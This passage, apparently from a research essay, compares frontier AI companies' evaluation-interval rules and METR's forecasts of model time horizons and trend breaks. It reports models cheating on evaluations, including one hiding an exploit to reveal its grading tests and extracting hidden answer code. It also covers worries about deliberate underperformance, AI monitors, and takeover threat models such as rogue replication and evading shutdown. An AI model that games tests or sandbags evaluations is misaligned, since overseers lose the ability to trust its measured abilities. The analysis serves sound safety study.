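In the earlier formula, these conditions require d, the step in ability, to be close to zero or negative. The provider therefore doesn't need to show that the ability grows smoothly or forecast how far it will rise. The requirement on d makes the EU's exemption much narrower than Anthropic's fourfold rule, and a new flagship model would normally fail the benchmark condition. The main danger is that the benchmarks may be so easy that both models score close to the maximum.

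A provider that meets the conditions for a given risk may release the model without having independent outside evaluators test it for that risk. It also need not give outside evaluators free access to the model for that purpose after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider can skip updating its report to the AI Office every six months. The provider must still do its own assessment of the model, so the savings resemble Anthropic's with Opus 4.1.

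The code also covers cases where a reference model loses its status, for example because its risks turn out to be greater than the provider believed. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work it skipped. Anthropic's fourfold rule had no equivalent provision. The AI Act's underlying obligations also bind providers that do not sign the code, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

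### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger for new work | Baseline | Time limit | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold effective compute | Last evaluation | Three months | Little; the board had to approve changes to the policy |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Fourfold effective compute | Last model with a comprehensive assessment | Six months of other improvements | The officer could order more testing |
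| Anthropic, February 2026 | "Significantly more capable" | Models in the latest Risk Report | Risk Report every three to six months | Anthropic decides what is significant |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Significantly more capable" | All models with publicly analysed risks | As above, with a 30-day rule for some internal models | Anthropic decides what is significant |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Twofold effective compute or a major breakthrough | Last evaluation | None fixed | OpenAI could test more often |
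| OpenAI, April 2025 | New frontier model, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain | Existing reports on capabilities and safeguards | None fixed | OpenAI decides what is unexpected |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold effective compute | Last evaluation | Three months of fine-tuning progress | An aim, not a firm commitment |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New frontier model, or a materially better version | Earlier version of the same model | None fixed | Google DeepMind decides what is material |
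| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Every new model with systemic risk, with less work if "similarly safe or safer" | A safe reference model | Six months to replace a reference that loses its status | The provider decides, subject to the AI Office |

### What the numbers rest on

The best argument for rules like these is that evaluators have limited time. Anthropic lengthened its three-month interval because the schedule had led teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. It finished one round three days late and believes the delay made the tests better. At growth of 35-fold a year, effective compute doubles in about ten weeks, quadruples in just under five months and grows sixfold in about six months. Testing at every doubling would mean five rounds a year, or about five months of testing if a full round takes a month, and most rounds might find nothing.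 Two careful rounds could well reveal more. A threshold chosen in advance is also harder to adjust for convenience than a judgment made in the week before a launch.

The objection is that the companies never showed why their numbers were right. Anthropic explained why its buffer of six had to be larger than its interval of four, but that doesn't justify either number by itself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then chose intervals of two and six for much the same purpose. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, compares Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance and describes such schemes as setting levels of risk "roughly corresponding to model size or capabilities". An interval in compute is justified only to the extent that size and capabilities rise together.

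A company could derive an interval from its own data. If success on a dangerous task follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, the largest increase that keeps a model below the threshold is

K = 10^(ln(o_T/o_p)/b),

where o_T is the odds of success at the threshold, o_p is the predecessor's odds and b is the slope. With a threshold of 20%, the limits are as follows.

| Predecessor's success rate | Slope of 2 | Slope of 4 | Slope of 6 |
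|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18-fold | 4.2-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 10% | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |

A fourfold interval is about right in one of these six cases, shorter than necessary in another and too long in the rest. Even OpenAI's twofold interval is too long for a predecessor at 10% unless the slope is shallow. A fixed multiple cannot suit every threshold, because the safe interval depends on the margin and on how steeply the ability rises. A company that measured both could test less often when the margin is wide and more often when it is narrow, but it would still need to shorten the interval to allow for uncertainty in the slope.

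All three companies instead replaced their multiples with words such as "significantly", "unexpectedly" and "materially". The evidence had never supported the precision of the multiples, but the new wording made the rules harder to check. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could in principle have established whether a model had passed the fourfold mark. Anthropic still plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had decided a model was not significantly more capable, but would not have to examine whether that decision was right.

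## Safety reports that argued from earlier models

Most company rules allow a developer to rely on earlier tests without writing down why they still apply. METR wrote down such reasoning in two reports on OpenAI models, one on GPT-5 in August 2025 and one on the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Both reports cover two dangers that METR regards as steps towards an AI takeover: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run without humans and evades attempts to shut it down.

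Either danger could arise inside a company before the company releases a model. METR therefore wanted to reach a conclusion about the models OpenAI might build over the following months, as well as the current one. It tested the current model directly and used the result to draw a conclusion about the later ones.

### GPT-5 and the next increment

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time, at 2 hours 17 minutes. It concluded that further "incremental development" of similar models was unlikely to create either danger. METR used that term for a gain in capability no greater than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's architecture or in its tools and access. METR had estimated o3's horizon at 94 minutes on its original tasks, so the conclusion covered up to a roughly 1.5-fold increase in time horizon.

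This definition is circular, as METR acknowledged in November. The finding was meant to let people predict a future model's capability, but they would have to measure that capability to know whether the finding covers the model. METR said that in future it would define the step by inputs such as calendar time or compute.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two other innovations in the GPT-5 evaluation. An AI monitor checked GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that it was failing on purpose, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about matters METR could not see from outside. METR said the approach would need considerable work as models rapidly became more capable.

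### Was Codex-Max on trend?

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max even though the GPT-5 finding was meant to cover successors like it. The model's estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This estimate fell between the predictions of two trends from METR's original paper, a long-run trend in which the horizon doubles every seven months and a recent one in which it doubles every four.

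Codex-Max's gain over GPT-5 was only 18% in 104 days. A seven-month doubling time would have produced about 40%, so Codex-Max was above the slower trend only because GPT-5 had been further above it. This is good evidence that OpenAI's released models had not suddenly accelerated, but weaker evidence about the exact rate, because the top of the interval is almost five times the bottom, a gap equal to about nine months of progress on the faster trend. METR pointed out that much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both models alike, so the comparison between them is more precise than either estimate.

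METR then looked for reasons it might have badly underestimated the model. It found that some tasks were faulty and that the model had cheated on others. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of those.

| How METR scored the runs | 50% time horizon of Codex-Max |
|---|---|
| Standard method, with cheating as failure | 2 h 42 min |
| Without seven tasks that appeared faulty | 3 h 28 min |
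| With cheating as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Without the seven tasks and with cheating as success | 5 h 15 min (interval of 2 to 17.4 hours) |

Removing the seven tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by the same 28%, so it did not change how the two models compared. METR considered even the last row far from concerning. Like GPT-5, Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of two programming projects that METR thought would take a skilled person more than 20 hours, though it got noticeably further in one attempt.

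### The projection to April 2026

Having found no break in the trend, METR estimated the longest horizon that OpenAI's models might plausibly reach over the next six months:

1. It repeatedly resampled its own test data, a technique called bootstrapping. Each resample gave one estimate of Codex-Max's horizon and one of how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing.
2. It dated Codex-Max's horizon 60 days before the evaluation, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally.
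3. It extended each resample's horizon forward at that resample's growth rate.
4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results, so that only 2.5% of the projections were higher.

METR's result was a cautious 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Starting from the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes and including the 60-day head start, the seven-month trend reaches 5.3 hours by mid-April and the four-month trend reaches 8.8 hours. METR's figure is higher because it allows for a higher true starting point, faster growth, or both.

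METR thought that most reasonable versions of this method would give a bound below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours for the comparison with the two dangers. The increase from 13.4 to 20 hours equals about ten weeks of progress on the four-month trend. Confidential information from OpenAI made METR more confident in the 20-hour bound, but outsiders can't check that part of the reasoning.

METR then had to argue that models with a 20-hour horizon would still not pose either danger. Such a model would fail more than half the time on tasks longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it. METR expected the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, to be about four times shorter, so the model would also fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. To make researchers ten times as fast, AI would have to automate nearly all engineering,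 because in some areas checking AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it.

METR also relied on the gap between benchmarks and real work. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when trying to stock a vending machine. In METR's own trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. This part of the argument is also an inference from earlier models, because it assumes that models with a 20-hour horizon will fall short of their benchmark scores in practice roughly as much as models with a one-hour horizon did.

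### What OpenAI vouched for

Some of the premises concerned facts that only OpenAI knew. It told METR that the measured capabilities were consistent with trends based on the increase in effective training compute. It also said that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

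The assurance about effective compute matters because Codex-Max could probably recognise METR's tests. If the model had deliberately failed some of them, its scores might have been on trend while its actual ability was well above it. An independent prediction from training compute could reveal this, since the measured ability would fall below the prediction. But OpenAI did not publish the baseline, the size of the increase or the range of scores that would have counted as consistent. If the range was wide, the check could have missed a substantial jump.

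METR had other evidence against deliberate failure. It examined the written reasoning in 81 runs and found no sign that the model had considered failing on purpose. The AI monitor used for part of this work had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR also argued that Codex-Max was probably too unreliable to sabotage a test in a sophisticated way, because its 80% horizon seemed to be below two hours, judging from earlier models.

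That last argument has the advantage that Codex-Max could not have tampered with the evidence from earlier models. But it works only if the new model was not much more capable than they were, which is what the tests were supposed to establish. The other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared help make the argument less circular, as does the compute assurance if it is accurate.

METR had little time to recheck its results. On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected them and that METR should ideally repeat the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the final text. METR says it changed no conclusions at their request, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

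The forecast's main weakness, which METR acknowledged, was that it could not rule out a break in the trend caused by an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. METR also noted that it had been making forecasts of this kind for only about eight months. The 97.5th percentile covers uncertainty about past growth and the starting point, but not a change in the growth rate. If there was a 10% chance of a break, and a break would push the horizon past the bound half the time, the total chance of exceeding the bound would be about 7%, almost three times the nominal 2.5%. If OpenAI's horizon had doubled every two months, the simpler calculation above would have given about 28 hours by mid-April.

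### The forecast against the outcome

METR later published estimates for several models released during the forecast period, using the larger task suite it adopted in January 2026.

| Model | Developer | Release | 50% time horizon, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min |
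| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | April 2026 | Probably at least 16 h |

OpenAI's measured models stayed well within the bound. Less than four months after Codex-Max, GPT-5.4 had a horizon about 1.4 times as long, close to what the slower, seven-month trend would predict.

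The original forecast used the old tasks, however, so the figures are not directly comparable. METR (2026) said in January that the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The estimate for Codex-Max rose 46%, from 2 hours 42 minutes in the November report to 3 hours 57 minutes on the new suite. If the bound rises in proportion, it becomes almost 20 hours, or about 18 hours if the conversion starts from METR's later estimate on the old suite, 2 hours 53 minutes. OpenAI's measured models are far below both figures.

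The conversion weakens the safety argument. A bound of 13.4 hours was well below the 20-hour horizon that METR judged acceptable, but a converted bound of 18 to 20 hours leaves little or no margin. METR based that judgment on what people can do in 20 hours, so a new set of test tasks gives no reason to raise the level.

GPT-5.4's estimate also depends on whether exploiting the tests counts as success. An AI-generated news report by Smith gives METR's preliminary result as 5.7 hours by the standard method, but about 13 hours if exploits count. The 13-hour figure is just under the original bound. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that had affected its measurements, so small differences between models in the table may not be real.

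This supports the method only modestly. A bound meant to hold 97.5% of the time should usually hold even if the forecaster has somewhat misjudged the trend. METR had also not published an estimate for GPT-5.5 by its May 2026 update, and the forecast covered models that OpenAI might have been using only internally. A METR researcher's ordinary forecasts for 2026 fared worse. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the researcher wrote that their 14 January predictions about software engineering felt much too conservative a month later.

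METR's successful forecast covered only OpenAI's models. METR had estimated growth from those models, and its statement that takeover risk was very low applied to agents that OpenAI would develop. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice GPT-5.4's horizon but was still below the original bound of 13 hours 25 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview exceeded that bound within the forecast period, so the bound did not hold for every company. Mythos Preview may also have exceeded the converted bound, but METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with this suite.

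### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing measurement

By June 2026 METR could no longer place an OpenAI model on the trend. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual agent software. In one case it hid an exploit in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests that would judge its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

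METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The table compares these figures with Codex-Max's horizon on the new suite, seven months earlier.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Doubling time since Codex-Max |
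|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | About 145 days |
| Discarded | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | About 53 days |
| As success | Over 270 h | Not meaningful | Under 36 days |

The first row is close to METR's trend since 2023, in which the time horizon doubles every 131 days. The other two would be sharp accelerations. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Even under the standard method, the interval includes the 20-hour level that METR used as its upper limit in November.

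None of these ways of handling runs in which the model cheated is satisfactory for an inability argument. Counting them as failures can make the model seem less able than it is, because it might have succeeded if it had worked honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In November, METR had measured Codex-Max and checked the result against the trend, but in June it used the trend as evidence about Sol, which it could not measure well. Earlier models would have followed the same trend whether or not Sol was going to depart from it, so the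 conclusion must rest mostly on the other benchmark scores. METR gave no figures for those scores in its summary.

The difficulty continued after Sol. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update on public models, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Claude models judged against stronger ones

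In its recent safety findings, Anthropic relies more on the downward form of the inference. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 compare each model with a stronger or similar one that Anthropic had already assessed. The reference model was Mythos Preview for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 for Opus 5, although the automated chemical and biological tests alone could not show whether Opus 5 or Mythos 5 was stronger.

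By September 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the order had come to vary by domain. The table gives Anthropic's comparisons with Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Domain | Opus 5.5 compared with Mythos 5.1 | What the comparison can support |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Only modestly different | Carrying a finding over to a similar model |
| AI research and development | At the same level or slightly above | An upward inference over a small step |
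| Cyberattacks | As good or better on every reported test | No downward inference |
| Simulated influence campaigns | Slightly less capable, in a version with reduced safety training | A downward inference |

Only the last row is a clear case of inferring from a stronger model to a weaker one. For cyberattacks, Anthropic had to rely on direct tests, in which it saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of offensive capability. It also temporarily widened the safety margin against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

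On biology, Anthropic's argument was more specific than a comparison of average scores. Anthropic had identified weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it thought kept that model below the threshold for novel weapons. It found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them, which limited how well the model could replace scarce human experts. Checking for specific missing skills partly addresses the worry that the earlier model lacked only one skill and its successor has acquired it. The conclusion still depends on whether the remaining weaknesses are enough by themselves to prevent the harm, and on whether a user with some expertise could make up for them.

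The choice of reference model also affects how large the step looks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model a "major step up from Opus 5", while the system card describes it as only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 on biological risk. The two statements are compatible because they use different baselines and measure different things. A reader therefore can't judge the size of a step until the developer names both the reference model and the domain.

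A model's willingness to cause harm need not match its rank in ability. In tests without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from computer users less often than any other model in the comparison. Nobody could predict that low refusal rate from a finding that a similar model lacked an ability.

### When Anthropic could not rule out the threshold

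The clearest contrast is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 without having already cleared a stronger model. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it added the safeguards without first establishing that the model had this ability.

This follows from placing the burden of proof on the developer. If Opus 4 lacked the ability, the main harm from the safeguards was some unnecessary refusals and restrictions, including for legitimate biologists. Releasing it without safeguards could have done far more harm if it had the ability.

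The two possible errors also have different consequences when a developer carries a finding over to a later model. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known weapons and uses the same expanded biological safeguards as it did for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If that presumption is wrong, the company has been too careful. It also treats Opus 5.5 as unable to help enough with novel weapons to reach the higher threshold, and a mistake there would leave out necessary protections. A developer should therefore demand much stronger evidence to carry over a finding of inability than to carry over a presumption of danger.

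### Old findings and new tests

The main objection to these comparisons, which also applied to Opus 4.1, is that any ability testers missed in the reference model could go unnoticed in the new one too. A developer could even make the reference model look safer by testing it poorly.

The best reply is that Anthropic still tested Opus 5.5 directly. It ran chemical and biological evaluations, tested the model on cyberattacks and AI research, and gave outside groups access before release. These tests could have revealed a large gain that the comparison missed. They are less useful if the tests of both models share a weakness. If the same method underestimated Mythos 5.1, it may well underestimate Opus 5.5 by a similar amount, making the resemblance between them falsely reassuring.

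Outside testers can help if they use different tasks. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, half the minimum that the EU's code suggests for most evaluations. It tested the model on five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly, and another tested the model's reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR said the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic complied with any specific threshold. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

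Anthropic reported that this outside testing was consistent with its own finding that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its research staff, and that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Even a perfect comparison between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 could not establish the second part, which is about the whole company's rate of progress, because both models might already be speeding up Anthropic's research.

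METR's newer approach deals with this more directly. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to analyse how much AI automation is accelerating capability growth inside a company. METR's first such study of Anthropic came out six weeks after Opus 5.5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

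Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used that study to argue that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the confidential version. Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. They disagree partly about whether AI alone must double the rate of progress. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed, AI alone would make progress 1.6 times as fast. Cotra reads the policy as requiring only that progress has doubled and that automation is a plausible cause.

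Outsiders cannot easily resolve this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right.

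## Models that broke the trend

In its November 2025 forecast for OpenAI, METR could not rule out a trend break, meaning a model much more capable than the earlier trend predicted. Less than five months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend line for the company's earlier models. Anthropic measured the departure and gave an explanation for it, and several outside groups made their own estimates, so we can check which inferences from its predecessor would have been correct.

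### Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

Anthropic used its own version of Epoch's capability index and kept only the models that had set a new high when they came out, each at its strongest settings. It then fitted one straight line up to a chosen model, called the breakpoint, and another from there on. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got slope ratios (the second slope divided by the first) between 1.86 and 4.3.

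The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the breakpoint is Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is Claude Opus 4.6. The ratio of new slope to old is so much larger in the second case because Mythos Preview came out only two months after Opus 4.6. A jump of 6 points adds 36 points a year to a slope measured over two months, but only 12 to one measured over six. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how fast later models will improve.

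In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, equal to about five months of progress at that rate, and Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above it.

The trend line rises 2.3 points over the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, the true gain was about 8 points, three and a half times the forecast. Suppose Opus 4.6 completed some dangerous task 5% of the time, and the task's curve has a slope of 0.3, the steeper of the two used earlier to illustrate the index. A developer relying on the trend would have expected the next model to succeed about 10% of the time, but an 8-point gain would raise the success rate to 37%.

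The size of the break is uncertain. Most benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few helped determine its score. Anthropic found that the upward bend remained when it removed groups of benchmarks or models, but that the size of the bend varied considerably. The company worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could favour or hide the model's strengths.

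### Why it happened

Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from the AI models of the time. It gave outside reviewers more detail than it published. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz instead credits the model's larger size. Both could be true. If the cause was size, effective compute probably increased a lot, and nobody should have called the step modest. If it was a research advance, the methods claim in the argument tree failed. Anthropic published neither the training compute nor the advance, so outsiders can't tell which it was.

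In either case, Anthropic had some warning. Early in training, staff saw signs that the model would be very capable, and for the first time they held a 24-hour alignment review before making an early version widely available inside the company on 24 February. Anthropic later classed the finished model as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6 and tested it at length. A developer in this position would not have relied on the upward form of the inference, which requires a small step between models. The break is stronger evidence against the forward form, because anyone outside the company who had extended the trend would have expected an ordinary model in April.

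### One company's line or everyone's

*How good is Mythos?*, an essay from May 2026, objects that Anthropic's chart contains only Anthropic's models. It estimates that Mythos Preview would be about one month ahead of trend on Epoch's public index, which covers all the leading companies, or two months ahead with some benchmarks replaced or added. On this view, Mythos Preview mostly brought Anthropic level with, or slightly ahead of, the industry trend.

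Anthropic's earlier models are a better comparison than the industry trend when inferring what the new model can't do, because the evidence that it lacked a capability would have come from Opus 4.6. A model can be on trend for the industry and still improve on its predecessor by much more than its developer expected.

The essay also questions the date it uses for Mythos Preview. It dates other models by their general release, but Mythos Preview by its announcement, since Anthropic never released it generally. Dating it two months later would remove 2.3 of the 5.8 points. That correction makes sense for comparing products, but for a danger that could arise inside the company, such as automated AI research, the relevant date is earlier than the announcement.

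### How far ahead in cyberattacks

Estimates of Mythos's cyberattack capabilities differ even more. *How good is Mythos?* pooled several tests and put the model about three weeks ahead of trend, with 2.6 months as the 90th percentile. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber index and put the model about seven months ahead.

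| Estimate | Comparison | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general index | Claude models only | About 5 |
| *How good is Mythos?*, general index | All leading developers | 1 (−1 to 3.7), or 2 (0.3 to 4.5) with other benchmarks |
| *How good is Mythos?*, cyber tests | All leading developers | 0.75 (90th percentile 2.6) |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | All leading developers | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) |

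Evaluators disagree about the model's cyberattack capabilities partly because they tested different versions. Some had an early checkpoint, a snapshot that Anthropic took before the final version, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. Epoch AI found that the early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of trend. The April version was about seven months ahead, so the two versions differed by roughly four months of ordinary progress. A developer who tested an early checkpoint and assumed that the result still applied at release would have been wrong about the model's level, even though they were inferring from an earlier version of the same model.

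The two analyses also treat saturated tests differently. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* presents this as the best evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated because some of its problems are unclear. If so, two very different models could score about the same. Much of the lead in Epoch's index comes from newer, harder tests, which makes Epoch's estimate more convincing for the April version, though its interval is wide.

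The British AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a break in the trend, and reached the limits of its tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend. Over six months, the horizon would grow 1.7-fold at the first rate and 2.4-fold at the second, so a forecast made in November would have been too low even before the break.

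AISI had to limit how much text the new models could process on each task, because without the limit their success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

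The jump was clearer in developing exploits, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack, than in finding flaws. Epoch AI separates the two skills, and its index mostly measures exploit development. In earlier testing by Anthropic, Opus 4.6 developed working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic later turned this into a formal test, with some of the browser's defences removed, and Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably.

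The evidence is mixed on whether Mythos Preview broke the trend in finding software flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they may have found more flaws because they searched harder. Epoch AI also notes that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. This suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

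The increase in reported flaws is weak evidence of a break because it could come from the better model or from the larger effort spent searching. Separating the two effects would require giving Opus 4.6 the same money and the same software to search. For the same reason, a developer should fix the testing budget when comparing two models.

### What Opus 4.6 would have suggested

The table compares what a developer would have concluded about Mythos Preview in each domain, had it carried over its findings on Opus 4.6 instead of testing the new model, with what the direct tests found.

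| Domain | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Would the old finding have held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards already in place | More capable, with a similar overall risk profile | Yes, but it was not a finding of inability |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Below the threshold | Similar picture, with substantial uncertainty | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Below the threshold | Above trend but still below the threshold | Yes, with less confidence |
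| Attack on a small simulated network | Never completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts, later 6 of 10 | No |
| Developing exploits | Rarely succeeded | Succeeded reliably | No |
| Finding software flaws | Already strong | Probably stronger, by an unclear amount | Inability was already doubtful |

The inference would have been correct in the domains where Anthropic's policy sets capability thresholds, but wrong in the domain that led the company to withhold the model. Anthropic noted that its policy did not require it to restrict the release. This pattern could not have been predicted from the averages, because a 5.8-point jump on a general index could also have come with a large gain in biology and a small one in hacking.

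"Yes" in the table means only that Anthropic's tests of the new model led to the same conclusion. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about AI research than it had been for any earlier model. In outside testing on an unpublished machine learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic relied mostly on daily use, in which the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, and admitted that this judgment was hard to explain to outsiders.

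The network attack is the best example of what a closer look at the predecessor could have shown. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. The early checkpoint was the first model to finish it, but it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 reached step 28 in its best attempt.

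The success rate rose from 0% to 30%, but the number of steps completed improved only moderately. Ten failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, so three successes from the next model would not be very surprising. A developer who had counted steps would have known that Opus 4.6 was close and had no reason to claim a wide margin. The newer checkpoint's six successes are harder to explain by chance. In three of ten attempts, that checkpoint also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

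### Did the trend return?

A single model above the trend line could reflect either a one-time jump or a faster pace of improvement. After a jump, later models should run parallel to the old line at a higher level, while a faster pace would carry them further and further above it.

The next two models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, were less capable than Mythos Preview and were on the old trend line, so Anthropic's smaller models had not jumped yet. The first real test was Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic found that it was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 and called the original jump a "one-time event" that had moved the whole line up. Anthropic recalculates every score with each index update, so the table gives two sets of scores, with 95% intervals.

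| Model | June calculation | September calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (best snapshot) | 158.9 (156.2–162.8) | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 159.5 (156.3–165.5) |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 160.7 (157.4–167.1) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) |

The June scores rise at about 14 points a year from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, and the September scores rise at about 11 points a year from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. The old trend line rose at 13.6 points a year, so both rates are consistent with Anthropic's interpretation. The two rates are rough, because each gain is less than 3 points and each model's interval is at least 6 points wide. Recalculation alone lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points, or about seven weeks of progress.

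Opus 5 seems to be on the higher line too. In July Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. It is slightly ahead in the September index, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Anyone who used Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to predict Opus 5 would therefore have been surprised in July by a jump that had already happened in April in a different series of models.

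Other evidence suggests that the pace may also have increased. A single jump of 5.8 points would make the average rate over a year containing it about 1.4 times as fast. That could explain the low end of METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration (1.3 to 3 times), but not its central estimate of 2 times. However, the two organisations used different measures, and a few months of index scores are not enough to show whether the pace increased.

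The most reassuring result for inference from earlier models is that extrapolation worked again once the developer had a model on the new trend line. A forecast of Mythos 5 based on tests of Mythos Preview and the old rate of improvement would have been about right. Continuing the old line from Opus 4.6 would have produced forecasts about five months behind at every later release, until a new full round of tests reset the starting point.

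### o1, o3 and reasoning before answering

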